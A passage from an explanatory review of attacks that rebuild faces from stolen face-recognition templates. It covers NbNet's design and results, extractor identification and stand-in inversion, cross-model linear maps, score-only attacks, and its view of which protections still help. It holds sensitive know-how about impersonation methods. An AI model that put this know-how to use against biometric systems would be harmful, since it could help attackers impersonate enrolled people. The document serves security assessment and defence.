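The network expands the template's 128 numbers into 409,600 values, then reduces these to the 76,800 values of the picture. All the information about the victim comes from the 128 numbers. The rest comes from the network's weights, about 3.4 million in the larger version of NbNet, which hold what it learned about faces in general. A vast number of pictures share any given template, but the network always produces the same one from it.

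Mai and colleagues first built a plain network of this shape, with one transposed convolution per block, and examined its channels. Many were noisy or nearly copies of one another, and they lacked detail. The team argued that this was partly because a plain block computes every channel from the same inputs and passes them all to the same next block, so nothing pushes the channels to differ.

Their remedy was to have the transposed convolution make only half of a block's channels. Ordinary convolutions then make the other half, eight at a time, from channels already made in the same block. Those existing channels are the neighbours that give NbNet its name. In the fifth block, which has 32 channels, the transposed convolution makes 16. An ordinary convolution reads those 16 and makes eight more, and another makes the last eight.

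The two versions of NbNet differ in what the later convolutions read. Write D for the channels from the transposed convolution and G₁, G₂ and so on for the groups of eight. In both versions G₁ comes from D. After that,

version A: Gₚ = convolution of Gₚ₋₁

version B: Gₚ = convolution of D, G₁, …, Gₚ₋₁ together

and the block's output is all the channels side by side. In the first block, which has 32 groups, the last convolution reads eight channels in version A and 504 in version B. Version A is therefore smaller, with about 2.3 million weights against 3.4 million. Both are smaller than the plain network, which has 4.4 million, so any advantage they have over it does not come from size.

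Mai and colleagues found that the channels from the transposed convolution in the new blocks were less noisy and less repetitive than before, and that the neighbouring groups added detail about the target face.

### Two ways to score a rebuilt face

Training adjusts the weights to make the rebuilt face x′ resemble the original x, which requires a number for how far apart they are, called the loss. Mai and colleagues tried two. The simpler one compares pixels:

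R(x, x′) = (|x₁ − x′₁|ᵏ + |x₂ − x′₂|ᵏ + … + |x_M − x′_M|ᵏ)^(1/k),

where M is the number of pixel values. They chose k = 1, which reduces this to adding up the absolute differences, and took the average. If three pixels should be 100, 150 and 200 and the network produces 110, 150 and 180, the differences are 10, 0 and 20, and the average loss is 10.

Pixel loss penalizes a network for missing details that the template may not contain. Suppose a lamp made every pixel of the original photograph 20 steps brighter. FaceNet's training makes its templates less sensitive to lighting, so the template would contain little information about the lamp. A network that reproduced the face perfectly without the extra brightness would still have an average loss of 20, twice the loss in the example above. Mai and colleagues point out that recovering such details is hard, and also unnecessary because a recognition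 system discards them again.

The alternative is perceptual loss. It passes both pictures through another network and compares the results:

R(x, x′) = ½ |F(x) − F(x′)|²,

where F stands for the output of an intermediate layer of VGG-19, a public network trained to classify everyday photographs. A layer of this kind responds to edges, textures and small shapes, so two pictures of the same face can get similar outputs even though many of their pixels differ.

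Training with this loss requires the gradients of VGG-19, which anyone can download, but only templates from FaceNet, so black-box access to FaceNet is still enough. Neither loss directly rewards a high FaceNet score, which makes the acceptance rates more convincing than the perfect result of Cole and colleagues.

### Faces of people who don't exist

Training aims to choose the weights θ of the network g that minimise the average of R(x, g(f(x))) over faces x, where f is the extractor. The victim could be anyone, so the average should cover as many different people as possible.

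Public collections fall short here because researchers assembled them for training recognition systems, which need many photographs of each person. Mai and colleagues could download 1.94 million pictures from VGG-Face, a collection of web photographs, but these show only 2,622 people, about 740 each. From Multi-PIE, a laboratory collection, they used 150,760 frontal photographs of 337 people. All the photographs of one person have similar templates, so 740 of them are little more useful for this purpose than a few.

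They therefore trained a generator, a network that turns a list of random numbers z into a picture of a face, r(z). It is trained against a second network that learns to distinguish its pictures from real photographs. Replacing x by r(z) in the average gives an unlimited supply of training pairs. The generator makes a face, FaceNet turns the face into a template, and NbNet learns to reconstruct the face from the template. The pictures need no identity labels, and most don't show a real person.

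The generator learned from the same 2,622 or 337 people, so it isn't obvious that training on its faces should help. Mai and colleagues argued that it can produce new identities as well as new poses and expressions, and they tested this by training the larger NbNet, version B, with and without it. In the same-image test on LFW, at a FAR of 0.1%, the network reached 89.52% when trained on generated faces and 72.53% when trained directly on the VGG-Face photographs. With Multi-PIE the gap was larger, at 67.86% against 34.87%.

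Adding real people, by contrast, did not improve the result on this test. Mai and colleagues also trained on a mixture of VGG-Face, Multi-PIE and CASIA-WebFace, a third collection with 10,575 people, and got 71.62%, slightly below VGG-Face alone. So the number of people cannot fully explain the gain, and a constant supply of new pictures may matter as much.

### The test on LFW

Mai and colleagues used an unmodified open-source implementation of FaceNet as the extractor in all of these experiments. They followed a standard protocol with ten trials. An average trial on LFW has 9,708 test photographs and about 47 million comparisons between different people. These comparisons, all between real photographs, set the threshold. At a FAR of 0.1%, about 47,000 of them score above it.

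In the same-image test, the best true accept rate (TAR) was 95.20%. At that rate, about 9,240 of the 9,708 rebuilt faces would pass, compared with about 10 if they were photographs of strangers.

For the same-person test, Mai and colleagues took the protocol's 156,915 pairs of different photographs of the same person and replaced one photograph in each pair with a rebuilt face. At a FAR of 0.1%, the best TAR was 58.05%, or about 91,000 pairs, where chance would give about 157. Real photographs reached 97.33%, or about 152,700 pairs, so rebuilt faces matched about 60% as often. At the looser FAR of 1.0%, the gap was much smaller, with 87.37% for rebuilt faces and 99.11% for real photographs.

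Mai and colleagues reported the average of the ten trials minus one standard deviation, so their figures are somewhat lower than those of a typical trial.

The abstract reports 95.20% and 58.05% together, but they come from different networks. NbNet-A reached 95.20% in the same-image test and 53.91% in the same-person test, while NbNet-B reached 94.37% and 58.05%. An attacker has to choose one network but loses little with either.

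### Studio photographs and identification

The second collection, FRGC v2.0, consists of frontal photographs taken under controlled conditions. FaceNet gives pairs of different people much higher scores in FRGC than in LFW, probably because everyone in FRGC faces the camera in much the same way. The threshold for a FAR of 0.1% is therefore 0.80 on FRGC, compared with 0.51 on LFW. At that FAR, a rebuilt face that scores 0.70 would easily pass on LFW but fail on FRGC. It would pass on FRGC at a FAR of 1.0%, where the threshold is 0.64.

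The best network, NbNet-B trained with Multi-PIE, reached 73.76% in the same-image test and 38.39% in the same-person test, where real photographs reached 94.30%. At a FAR of 1.0%, it reached 98.35% and 89.41%, respectively.

The choice of training photographs made a great difference. Networks trained on VGG-Face did best on LFW, which also comes from the web, but on FRGC none of them got above 32.66% in the same-image test or 8.65% in the same-person test. Networks trained on Multi-PIE did well on FRGC, which also shows posed frontal faces, and less well on LFW. The best figure for each collection therefore comes from the training set that suited it. An attacker who knew nothing about the enrolled people would have to guess which training set to use, or train several networks. But a bank's customers or a building's staff are not hard to guess about, so I would not put much weight on this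 as a defence.

In the third test, the system had to identify a person rather than give a yes-or-no answer. It compared each rebuilt face with a gallery of 994 portraits from Colour FERET, and an attempt succeeded if the right person's portrait scored highest, which is called rank-one identification. Guessing would succeed about once in a thousand tries. With faces rebuilt from the gallery portraits themselves, the best rate was 96.58% (960 of 994). With faces rebuilt from a second set of 992 portraits, with different facial expressions, it was 92.84% (921 of 992). The system correctly identified 981 of the real photographs in that second set.

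FERET also has two smaller sets that include the effects of ageing. In both, the system still identified most of the faces rebuilt from old templates. It identified 633 of 736 rebuilt faces in one set, compared with 721 of the real photographs, and 200 of 228 in the other, compared with 226.

Mai and colleagues concluded that a leaked template could identify more than 90% of the people in the database. That is true, but rebuilding the face doesn't help. An attacker with black-box access and a gallery of named photographs can compute templates for the gallery and compare the stolen template with them directly. The figures for real photographs come from this comparison, and they are higher. The FERET results do measure how much identity is preserved when a template is turned into a picture, without depending on a threshold.

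### What the design contributed

Mai and colleagues trained each network in several versions, so comparing them shows which of their ideas mattered. The table gives the results on LFW at a FAR of 0.1%. All the training data came from VGG-Face, through the generator except where noted.

| Method | Loss | Same-image TAR | Same-person TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | none | 100% | 97.33% |
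| Plain deconvolutional network | pixel | 70.22% | 26.22% |
| Plain deconvolutional network | perceptual | 84.65% | 45.63% |
| NbNet-A | pixel | 79.52% | 30.97% |
| NbNet-A | perceptual | 95.20% | 53.91% |
| NbNet-B | pixel | 89.52% | 37.09% |
| NbNet-B | perceptual | 94.37% | 58.05% |
| NbNet-B, no generated faces | pixel | 72.53% | 27.38% |
| Radial basis regression | none | 19.76% | 4.41% |

The plain network with perceptual loss already got 84.65% of its faces accepted, about 8,200 out of 9,708, so the weakness did not depend on the special blocks. On colour FERET, a plain network trained with Multi-PIE identified 96.07% of the gallery portraits, almost as many as NbNet-B, which identified 96.58%. The 2017 version of the work, which used ordinary deconvolutional networks and three attempts per target, already reached 85.48% in the same-image test on LFW, but only 14.71% in the same-person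 test. Passing the same-image test was fairly easy from the start, and most of the later progress was in the same-person test.

Perceptual loss made the largest difference there, raising the plain network's same-person result by 19 points. The new blocks then added a further 8 points in version A and 12 in version B. The comparison slightly favours perceptual loss, because Mai and colleagues applied it by further training the finished pixel-loss networks, and some of the gain may come from the extra training.

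The new blocks did not always help. When trained on Multi-PIE with perceptual loss, NbNet-A did worse than the plain network in both tests on LFW, reaching 21.75% against 41.21% in the same-person test. NbNet-B beat the plain network in the same-image test with either training set, but with Multi-PIE and perceptual loss it fell behind in the same-person test, at 37.30%. Generated faces also failed to help in one case, the same-person test on FRGC, where the VGG-Face version without them reached 4.05% against 3.60%, although both rates are so low that the difference means little.

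Mai and colleagues trained the regression method, but not the networks, on photographs from the same collection that they tested it on. They expected this to help it, but it still reached only 19.76% on LFW and 1.86% on FRGC in the same-image test. At a FAR of 0.1%, 19.76% is still nearly 200 times the rate at which strangers are accepted. A system that stored deep templates in 2013 would therefore already have been at some risk, but the attack usually failed until the deconvolutional networks made it succeed most of the time.

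The networks also run quickly. On a graphics processor, NbNet-B averaged 0.477 milliseconds per template, so a database of a million templates would take about eight minutes. On an ordinary processor it would take about 38 hours. Most of the computation goes into training, which the attacker does once for each extractor, whereas Adler's search had to start again for each person.

### One extractor, and no camera

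All of these rates are for one extractor. Another might discard more of the face or encode it in a way that is harder to learn. Jung, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Face Reconstruction Transfer Attack as Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, later ran NbNet on templates from six extractors and gave each rebuilt face the same-person test on LFW. When the same extractor was used for the template and the test, the acceptance rate was 84.68% for ResNet50, 82.91% for FaceNet, 30.17% for MobFace and 9.65% for Swin-S. Real photographs passed more than 99% of the time on all six.

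Jung and colleagues set their thresholds differently from Mai and colleagues, so their 82.91% for FaceNet doesn't contradict the earlier 58.05%. Some of the variation in results may reflect how well each copy of NbNet was trained. Even so, success on FaceNet does not guarantee success on other face recognition systems.

Mai and colleagues did not test their rebuilt faces on any system other than the one the template came from, and left this for future work. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2023), in *Face Reconstruction from Facial Templates by Learning Latent Space of a Generator*, compared nine earlier methods and found that none had been tested this way. When Jung and colleagues ran such a test, five other systems accepted 74.15%, 70.58%, 34.85%, 0.74% and 0.57% of the faces that NbNet had rebuilt from FaceNet templates. A thief with a stolen FaceNet template would have had a good chance of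 getting into some of these systems and almost no chance with others.

Mai and colleagues also left the camera out of their experiments and fed the rebuilt images straight into the extractor. The images are 160 by 160 pixels, which Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel class as low-resolution. They think such images are enough to evaluate a system's vulnerability under some assumptions, while high-resolution images make it possible to attack a system by showing a picture to its camera.

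The strictest setting in the reported tables is a FAR of 0.1%, at least a hundred times looser than Microsoft's figure for Windows Hello. A higher threshold would reject more of the rebuilt faces, especially in the same-person test, where lowering the FAR from 1.0% to 0.1% cut NbNet-B's TAR from 87.37% to 58.05%.

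## What an attacker needs to know about the extractor

The second premise of the argument for default security is that whoever steals a template does not have the extractor that made it, and that the template is meaningless without the extractor. Mai and colleagues tested neither claim in their NbNet experiments, because they let their attacker run the extractor. But their results do show how much the argument depends on this premise, since an attacker who can run FaceNet can usually turn a FaceNet template into a face that FaceNet accepts.

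### What "black box" means

Papers on template inversion classify attacks as white-box or black-box by the attacker's access to the extractor. *Approximating Optimal Morphing Attacks using Template Inversion* (2024) defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has all the extractor's parameters and can use them to rebuild the face. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't know how the extractor works inside. This definition doesn't specify what a black-box attacker can still do, and papers differ on this.

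Mai and colleagues used "black-box" to mean that the attacker could run any picture through the extractor and read its template. This is still the usual sense. *LBFTI* (2026), a method for rebuilding faces, also lets the attacker do this and hides only the network's design, weights and training. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Black-Box Face Recognition Systems via Zero-Order Optimization in Eigenface Space*, use the term for an attacker who sees only similarity scores. In fingerprint research, it can also mean that researchers test the rebuilt print on a different matcher from the one whose template they inverted.

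Tangari and colleagues use "black-box" only for attackers who can send queries. They also studied attackers who know nothing about the system, which is what an ordinary reader would probably take the term to mean.

| Access | What the attacker gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | The extractor's weights and gradients | Zhmoginov and Sandler |
| Queries | The template of any picture the attacker chooses | Mai and colleagues |
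| Scores only | How well a chosen picture matches an enrolled person | Razzhigaev and colleagues |
| None | Only the stolen template | Tangari and colleagues |

The default-security argument holds only under the conditions in the last row. If an attacker can send images to the extractor, the argument's premise is false, even if the company keeps the weights secret. Testing a rebuilt image on a different matcher shows whether other systems accept the image, not whether the attacker could make it.

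Many companies can't limit an attacker's access to their extractor. *Fuzzy Commitments Offer Insufficient Protection to Biometric Templates Produced by Deep Learning* (2020) assumes that an attacker can always get the system legitimately, by downloading an academic one or buying a commercial one. It calls this "whitebox access", but Mai and colleagues describe buying a developer's kit as a way to get a black-box extractor. Because the two papers label the same purchase differently, a company that reads "black-box attack" has to check what the attacker could do before deciding whether the result applies to its product.

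### Recognising an extractor by its templates

Tangari and colleagues' attacker has one stolen template and knows whether it came from a face or a finger. He can't run the extractor and doesn't know which one it is. But training a new network takes a very large collection of pictures, so developers often start from a published one and train it further on their own data (fine-tuning). An attacker can download the same published networks. If the system uses one of them unchanged and the attacker guesses which one, he has the extractor itself, including its weights, which is more than Mai and colleagues gave their attacker. If the developer fine-tuned the network, a correct guess gives him an approximation of the extractor.

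Tangari and colleagues trained a classifier to identify, from a single template, the network most likely to have produced it. This can work because some patterns in a network's templates don't depend on whose face was used. For example, if the third number is nearly always large in one network's templates and nearly always small in another's, one template is enough to suggest its source. The researchers rescaled the numbers first, so the classifier could not simply rely on their range.

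They used five face networks and five fingerprint networks. Reading numbers from inner layers as well gave them 24 extractors, which they grouped by template length because a thief can see that length. Each template had four candidate extractors, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The table shows how often the classifier was right. "Same people" means the attacker's own pictures included other pictures of the enrolled people, and "strangers" means they did not. "Differently prepared" means another program had cropped and aligned the faces, or the fingerprints came from another collection.

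| Template | Same people | Strangers | Differently prepared | Strangers, after heaviest fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face, 128 numbers | 93.33% | 90.01% | 78.66% | 61.06% |
| Face, 512 numbers | 95.55% | 92.11% | 81.60% | 65.23% |
| Face, 2,048 numbers | 99.78% | 99.08% | 87.22% | 67.22% |
| Fingerprint, 512 numbers | 97.32% | 96.09% | 91.88% | 66.43% |
| Fingerprint, 1,024 numbers | 97.84% | 96.24% | 91.95% | 68.59% |
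| Fingerprint, 2,048 numbers | 99.64% | 98.28% | 92.45% | 69.32% |

Mismatched pictures lowered the classifier's accuracy by 10 to 12 points on faces and 4 to 6 on fingerprints. Fine-tuning lowered it more, but only when there was a lot of it. The last column shows results after the developer had trained the network on another 55,000 to 60,000 pictures, and the classifier still identified the original network about two times in three.

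A real attacker would have to consider many more than four candidates, so Tangari and colleagues repeated the test with 105 networks from a public library, all general image classifiers that they had trained further on faces. Some templates now had 39 possible sources, and accuracy stayed between 96% and 99% at every template length. Even with a larger collection, the classifier always outputs one of its candidates, including when the true source is missing.

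### Rebuilding with a stand-in

Once the attacker has a likely source, he uses it as a stand-in for the real extractor. Tangari and colleagues ran public pictures through the stand-in and trained a second network to turn the resulting templates back into pictures. This second network is based on DCGAN, which uses transposed convolutions to turn random numbers into images, but it takes a template as input instead of random numbers. It produces images of 64 by 64 pixels, about a sixth as many pixels as NbNet's.

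The next table gives the share of rebuilt images that the real extractor accepted when the stand-in was the right network. Each cell lists the same-image result, then the same-person result, both at a FAR of 1%.

| Extractor | Same people | Strangers | Differently prepared |
|---|---|---|---|
| SENet50 (face) | 92.0% / 89.0% | 88.1% / 84.8% | 41.2% / 23.3% |
| VGG16 (face) | 87.9% / 75.7% | 83.2% / 72.6% | 39.3% / 31.9% |
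| ResNet50 (face) | 45.4% / 41.7% | 32.0% / 29.8% | 25.3% / 17.0% |
| OpenFace (face) | 35.3% / 27.4% | 35.1% / 34.9% | 32.3% / 31.1% |
| FaceNet (face) | 18.0% / 9.5% | 12.8% / 5.6% | 9.9% / 5.3% |
| ResNet (fingerprint) | 73.0% / 55.7% | 72.5% / 53.1% | 25.4% / 21.3% |

The highest figures, 92% for faces and 73% for fingerprints, are for an attacker who already has other pictures of the people he wants to impersonate, and so has less need of a rebuilt one. The strangers column is a fairer measure of the threat, and its figures for these two extractors are only slightly lower.

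These rates also leave out the chance of guessing the wrong network. In the strangers condition, the classifier correctly identified the source of 2,048-number templates, the size SENet50 produces, 99.08% of the time. If a wrong guess always fails, the attack succeeds in about 0.99 × 88.1%, or 87%, of cases. With differently prepared pictures, the same calculation gives 0.87 × 41.2%, or 36%. So uncertainty about the network reduces this attacker's success rate only slightly, while uncertainty about how the system crops and aligns its pictures cuts it by more than half.

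Some of the low rates probably reflect the rebuilding network more than the extractor. FaceNet accepted at most 18% of these faces at a FAR of 1%, but it had accepted 95.20% of NbNet's at a FAR of 0.1%, so an operator shouldn't take the 18% as evidence that FaceNet resists inversion. By Tangari and colleagues' measure of visual similarity, the faces rebuilt from FaceNet templates were closer to the originals than those from any other face extractor. A thief could therefore learn a good deal about someone's appearance from templates that work poorly for impersonation.

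In a third test, the system had to pick the right person from its list of enrolled people, where a random guess is right 0.3% of the time. The best rates were 73.3% for faces, with SENet50, and 41.8% for fingerprints. With differently prepared pictures, the system identified only 1.2% to 3.5% of rebuilt fingerprints, according to a table by Tangari and colleagues. They write 19% in the text, but that appears to be the average for the same-person test.

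To measure how much an attacker loses by knowing less, Tangari and colleagues also inverted ResNet50 with Dosovitskiy and Brox's approach, using the original data and every layer of the extractor. In the same-image test, 69.3% of the faces reconstructed this way passed, compared with 38.1% for the attacker with a stand-in. In the same-person test, the rates were 48.0% and 33.3%. In both tests, the attacker with a stand-in succeeded more than half as often as the one with full access.

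Several templates of one person make up for some of the missing knowledge. With differently prepared pictures, the same-person rate for ResNet50 rose from 17.0% with one template to 43.9% with ten, where an attack succeeded if any of the ten faces passed. Part of the rise comes from making more attempts, since at this FAR at least one of ten random strangers would pass about 10% of the time.

### Fine-tuning and wrong guesses

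Fine-tuning a network changes its templates, so a rebuilding network trained on the original version receives templates slightly different from those it learned from. Tangari and colleagues measured the effect on ResNet50 for faces and ResNet for fingerprints, but not on SENet50, so the baseline is not the 92%. After moderate fine-tuning, on 10,000 to 15,000 new pictures, acceptance in the same-image test fell from 38.1% to 35.1% for faces and from 71.8% to 54.8% for fingerprints. After 55,000 to 60,000 pictures, it was 7.1% for faces and 10.1% for fingerprints, and the same-person rates were 5.6% and 8.3%.

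Tangari and colleagues consider such heavy fine-tuning unlikely in practice, because developers usually have only moderate amounts of data. This is a fair point about fingerprints, for which large collections are scarce, but it is weaker for faces, because public collections are, as they note, large enough to train a new network from scratch.

Tangari and colleagues then removed the true network from the attacker's collection. The stand-in was always ResNet50, and the templates came from four other networks with the same template length. When the true network was SENet50, same-image acceptance was 9.0% with pictures of the same people, 6.9% with strangers and 3.0% with differently prepared pictures. The same-person rates were between 2.6% and 5.5%. Some of the rebuilt faces had the wrong gender. With the right stand-in, the same-image rates had been 92.0%, 88.1% and 41.2%. The comparison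 is imperfect because they had also trained this copy of SENet50 further on faces, but that alone is unlikely to explain so large a drop.

With pictures of the same people or of strangers, the attacker did best when the true network was ResNet50V2, a variant of the stand-in. The success rates in the same-image test were 25.1% and 15.5%, respectively. Tangari and colleagues attribute this to the two networks' similar design. With differently prepared pictures, though, the attacker's success rate was only 8.8% against ResNet50V2, compared with 12.1% against ResNeXt, another of the four networks.

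These results all use a FAR of 1%, the loosest setting commonly used in these papers and a thousand times higher than Microsoft's figure for Windows Hello. At that setting, strangers' faces would match about 1% of the time, so a rate of 3% is about three times higher. An unfamiliar extractor therefore protects templates against this attack, though not completely.

### One inverter for many extractors

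In October 2026, Shen and colleagues introduced GMoE-FTI, a method designed to work even if the attacker can't correctly guess which extractor made the template. It contains five small networks, called experts, each trained to invert the templates of one extractor: FaceNet, SphereFace, ArcFace, MagFace or SphereFace+. Another part estimates which extractor's templates a new template most resembles and mixes the experts' outputs accordingly. A ready-made face generator then produces an image from the result. The attacker has black-box access to those five extractors but not to the one that made the stolen template.

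They tested the method on LFW with the five extractors it had learned from and with seven it had never met.

| Extractors | Same-image, FAR 1% | Same-person, FAR 1% | Same-image, FAR 0.1% | Same-person, FAR 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five used in training | 92.5–99.8% | 61.3–76.1% | 88.2–99.2% | 41.5–57.2% |
| Seven unseen | 35.1–47.3% | 18.7–21.2% | 24.7–36.6% | 14.6–16.8% |

The abstract reports an average improvement of 40% in TAR, meaning 40 percentage points on the same-image test at a FAR of 1%. The average TAR on that test for the seven unseen extractors is 43%. Four earlier methods, all trained on ArcFace templates, got about 1% on most of the same extractors, which is the rate at which the test accepts strangers' photographs. On ArcFace itself, these methods had passed the same-image test more than 99.9% of the time. The second premise is therefore right to the extent that an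 ordinary inverter is useless on templates from the wrong extractor.

The claim that the method is universal rests on sorting published extractors into five categories by how their training rules shape the templates. Shen and colleagues trained one expert for each category, on the assumption that an unseen extractor will fall into one of them. But three of the categories each contain only one extractor, the one used in training. Six of the seven unseen extractors belong to ArcFace's category, and the seventh, AdaFace, belongs to MagFace's. Shen and colleagues tested no commercial extractors and none from outside the five categories.

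The experts' separate results also raise a doubt about the theory. If extractors in one category produced similar templates, the ArcFace expert alone should do fairly well on the six others in its category, but it got about 1% on each. Only the weighted mixture reached 35% to 47%, and when Shen and colleagues replaced the weights with a plain average, the result on AdaFace fell from 47.3% to 1.1%. They credit the weighting but don't explain how five experts that each fail on a template can succeed together. The figures are evidence that an attacker can sometimes succeed against an extractor he has never run, but they are much weaker evidence about which extractors are vulnerable.

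### Why different extractors arrange faces alike

An inverter built for one extractor fails on templates from another because the two networks represent the same face with different numbers. But the relations between faces are often similar across networks. *Canonical Face Embeddings* (2021) found that templates from many face networks become nearly equivalent after a linear map, which makes each new number a weighted sum of the old ones.

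Suppose one extractor gives Anna the template (1, 0), Ben (0, 1) and Clara (0.6, 0.8). A second extractor gives Anna (0, 1), Ben (−1, 0) and Clara (−0.8, 0.6), which is the same arrangement rotated by 90 degrees. Clara's two templates have a cosine similarity of 0.6 × (−0.8) + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0, so a system that compared them directly would classify them as different people. Within each extractor, Clara's similarity is still 0.6 with Anna and 0.8 with Ben. Anyone who has both of Anna's templates and both of Ben's can work out the rotation. Clara's first template is 0.6 of Anna's plus 0.8 of Ben's, so her second must be 0.6 × (0, 1) + 0.8 × (−1, 0) = (−0.8, 0.6).

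In *Deep CNN Face Matchers Inherently Support Revocable Biometric Templates*, Bhatta, King and Bowyer (2025) trained ten copies of the same network on the same photographs and found that the copies produced incompatible templates. Two photographs of one person, processed by different copies, typically scored as less similar than photographs of two strangers processed by one copy. They proposed that after a template was stolen, an operator could move the victim to another copy, which would make the stolen template useless for logging in.

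Rubab, Tong and Ross (2026), in *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks*, compared four face networks and ten general-purpose ones. When they searched one network's templates with a template from another, they found the right person about 2% of the time. Fitting a linear map between the two networks raised this to 97% for the face networks and 71% for the general-purpose ones, tested on people not used to fit the map. Maps fitted on one photograph collection also worked on another, averaging 95% for the face networks.

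They explain this by saying that faces vary in a limited number of ways, and all these networks learn to describe the same variation with different axes. Face networks also have much the same training goal as FaceNet, which pushes them to arrange faces in similar ways. Rubab and colleagues didn't test Bhatta and colleagues' copies, but networks with the same design and training data are unlikely to differ more than networks that share neither. A template stolen from a retired copy is therefore still useful to someone who can convert it.

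NbNet needed only the extractor's outputs, so it is a counterexample to Bhatta and colleagues' argument that inversion needs "precise knowledge of the model's training process, architecture details, and other specific information".

Rubab, Tong and Ross (2026), in *Unmasking Face Embeddings*, later converted face templates into the embeddings of public models that link images with text. Matching a celebrity's converted template against 500 names gave the right one up to 63% of the time, compared with 0.2% by chance. The success rate depended on how famous the person was, ranging in a test on LFW from 95.2% for the most-photographed people to 11.6% for those with a single picture. A public image generator could also produce a likeness from a converted template, with roughly the right age, hair and expression, but a face recognition network could barely match the image to the person.

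Fitting any of these maps requires templates of the same pictures from both networks. An attacker usually gets them by running the extractor, so a company that blocks this usually prevents him from fitting a map. But Rubab and colleagues point out that an attacker who has pictures and templates from two systems could also fit one.

Even pairs may not be essential. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translated between networks that turn text into lists of numbers, using only large unmatched sets of lists from each, a million in most experiments. In tests with 8,192 texts at a time, the correct list was the closest match to the translated one for 82% to 100% of texts, depending on the networks, although a few networks were similar enough to each other to need no translation. On patient records, a kind of text absent from the training data,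 the rate ranged from 1% to 100%. These results don't show that the method would work on faces, but they make it risky to assume that a lack of pairs will always stop an attacker.

### Attacks that need only scores

Some services never release a template but return a score for how well a picture matches an enrolled person. Adler exploited such scores in 2003. Razzhigaev and colleagues rebuilt faces from an ArcFace system's scores alone, then tested them on the task of deciding whether two LFW pictures show the same person. With a rebuilt face in each matching pair, ArcFace was right 99.78% of the time, against 99.83% with real photographs. FaceNet was right 92.23% of the time on the same rebuilt faces.

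These figures are accuracies over matching and non-matching pairs together, so guessing would score 50%. They can't be compared directly with the TARs above, but they still show that keeping the extractor secret gives little protection if its owner gives out exact scores without limit. The attack needs tens of thousands of scores for each face, so a service can prevent it by limiting attempts or by answering only yes or no.

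### Which secrets still help

Hiding an extractor's weights gives little protection if other people can run it. NbNet succeeded without the weights, and an attacker can also use queries to get the pairs for a linear map. A company that sells its extractor as software should assume that a thief can get both the template and the extractor, so the second premise is false for its customers.

Stopping outsiders from running the extractor helps much more, provided the extractor is not a lightly adapted public network. In Tangari and colleagues' experiments, heavy fine-tuning cut same-image acceptance to between 7% and 10%, and using the wrong stand-in for SENet50 cut it to between 3% and 9%. Shen and colleagues reached 35% to 47% on unseen extractors, which suggests that Tangari's figures overstate the protection, at least for networks with published training rules. Nobody in these experiments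 attacked a proprietary extractor built from scratch, so the protection it offers could be stronger than in any of these tests, or could weaken as methods improve.

A low success rate also matters less to an attacker who has a whole database. If 7% of the faces rebuilt from 100,000 stolen templates pass, the attacker has 7,000 usable faces, compared with 1,000 that would pass by chance at a FAR of 1%. With the same 7% success rate, an attack on one particular person will probably fail.

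The extractor also has to stay secret for as long as the templates matter. Every device or server that runs it holds a copy, and one leaked copy exposes every template the extractor has produced, including those stolen years earlier. The operator can then replace the extractor and enrol everyone again, as Bhatta and colleagues propose, so that the old templates no longer open accounts. But the thief can still use the old extractor to find out what the people in the stolen database look like.

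## How much of the rebuilt face comes from the template

The third premise of the argument for default security is that any image made from a template shows an invented face, plausible but not the person's own. Newer methods have made this harder to judge because they produce sharp, lifelike portraits of up to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels even when they invert a template badly. The realism comes from a face generator that other researchers had already trained on ordinary photographs. Testing the premise therefore requires separating what the generator supplies from what the template does.

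### The picture, the person and the accepted face

Suppose a clinic's database leaks, including a template made from a photograph of Maria, who is 58. The photograph shows her with short grey hair, standing in her kitchen. An attacker turns the template into a sharp portrait of a woman of about 40 with long dark hair, in front of a plain wall. The eyes, nose and mouth are Maria's. The portrait scores 0.62 on the clinic's system, above the 0.51 threshold for a match. The attacker has recovered Maria's face if that means producing an image the system accepts as her, but not if it means reproducing the photograph.

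| Target | What counts as success | How researchers measure it | Maria's portrait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same picture | The image reproduces the photograph | Differences in pixels, structure or texture | Fails |
| Same person | The image shows the person's own face | Human judges, other photographs, other extractors | Probably succeeds |
| Accepted face | The system matches the image to the template | The system's own score | Succeeds |

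A system can also accept a face that is plainly somebody else's. In *IdDecoder*, Le and Carlsson (2023) built two attacks from the same design. One produces a face that looks like the person behind the template. The other produces a "non-identical clone", a face that people would easily tell apart from the victim's but that the system accepts as the victim. They used a second extractor instead of human judges, so a clone had to pass the attacked system's threshold and score well below the second extractor's. They report that such faces can typically be found, which is why the same-person target needs judges other than the attacked system.

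### Why the first networks drew blurred faces

A network trained to match faces pixel by pixel averages all the faces that fit a template, as Dosovitskiy and Brox's network did with photographs. If half the faces that fit Maria's template had long hair and half had short, her hair would come out blurred.

Dai, Shen and colleagues (2025) give another reason in *CLIP-FTI*. Early networks such as NbNet had no strong face generator, so they had to learn both to read a template and to draw a face, and they did not draw well enough to produce fine detail.

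A group at Idiap, a Swiss research institute, kept this approach but improved the network. In *Face Reconstruction from Deep Facial Embeddings using a Convolutional Neural Network* (2022), Otroshi Shahreza, Krivokuca and Marcel inverted 512-number templates from two extractors, ArcFace and ElasticFace. Their network has six blocks, each with one transposed convolution, three ordinary ones, and shortcuts that carry earlier values to later steps.

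The group later described training a network of this kind by comparing the rebuilt face with the original in four ways: pixels, local patterns of brightness and contrast, the outputs of a general image network (as in NbNet's perceptual loss), and the distance between the two faces' templates. The last comparison, called the identity loss, directly rewards the network for producing a face that the recognition system accepts, which NbNet's training did not do.

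The rebuilt faces measured 112 by 112 pixels, and *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models* (Han, Li and Denzler, 2026) describes the results of such networks as highly blurred. Despite the blur, the system accepted the rebuilt faces about as often as real photographs when the Idiap group gave the network 90% of each ArcFace template. On LFW, at a FAR of 0.1%, it accepted 96.57% of the rebuilt faces and 96.40% of the real photographs.

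### What a ready-made generator supplies

StyleGAN is a face generator from 2019 with several later versions. Its first network turns a list of random numbers into a second list, the latent code, and its second network draws a face from that code. In Le and Carlsson's summary, the first four of the code's 18 layers set pose, face shape and general hairstyle, the next four set smaller features such as whether the eyes are open, and the rest set colours and fine texture. Every code from the right region gives a complete face with skin, hair and a background.

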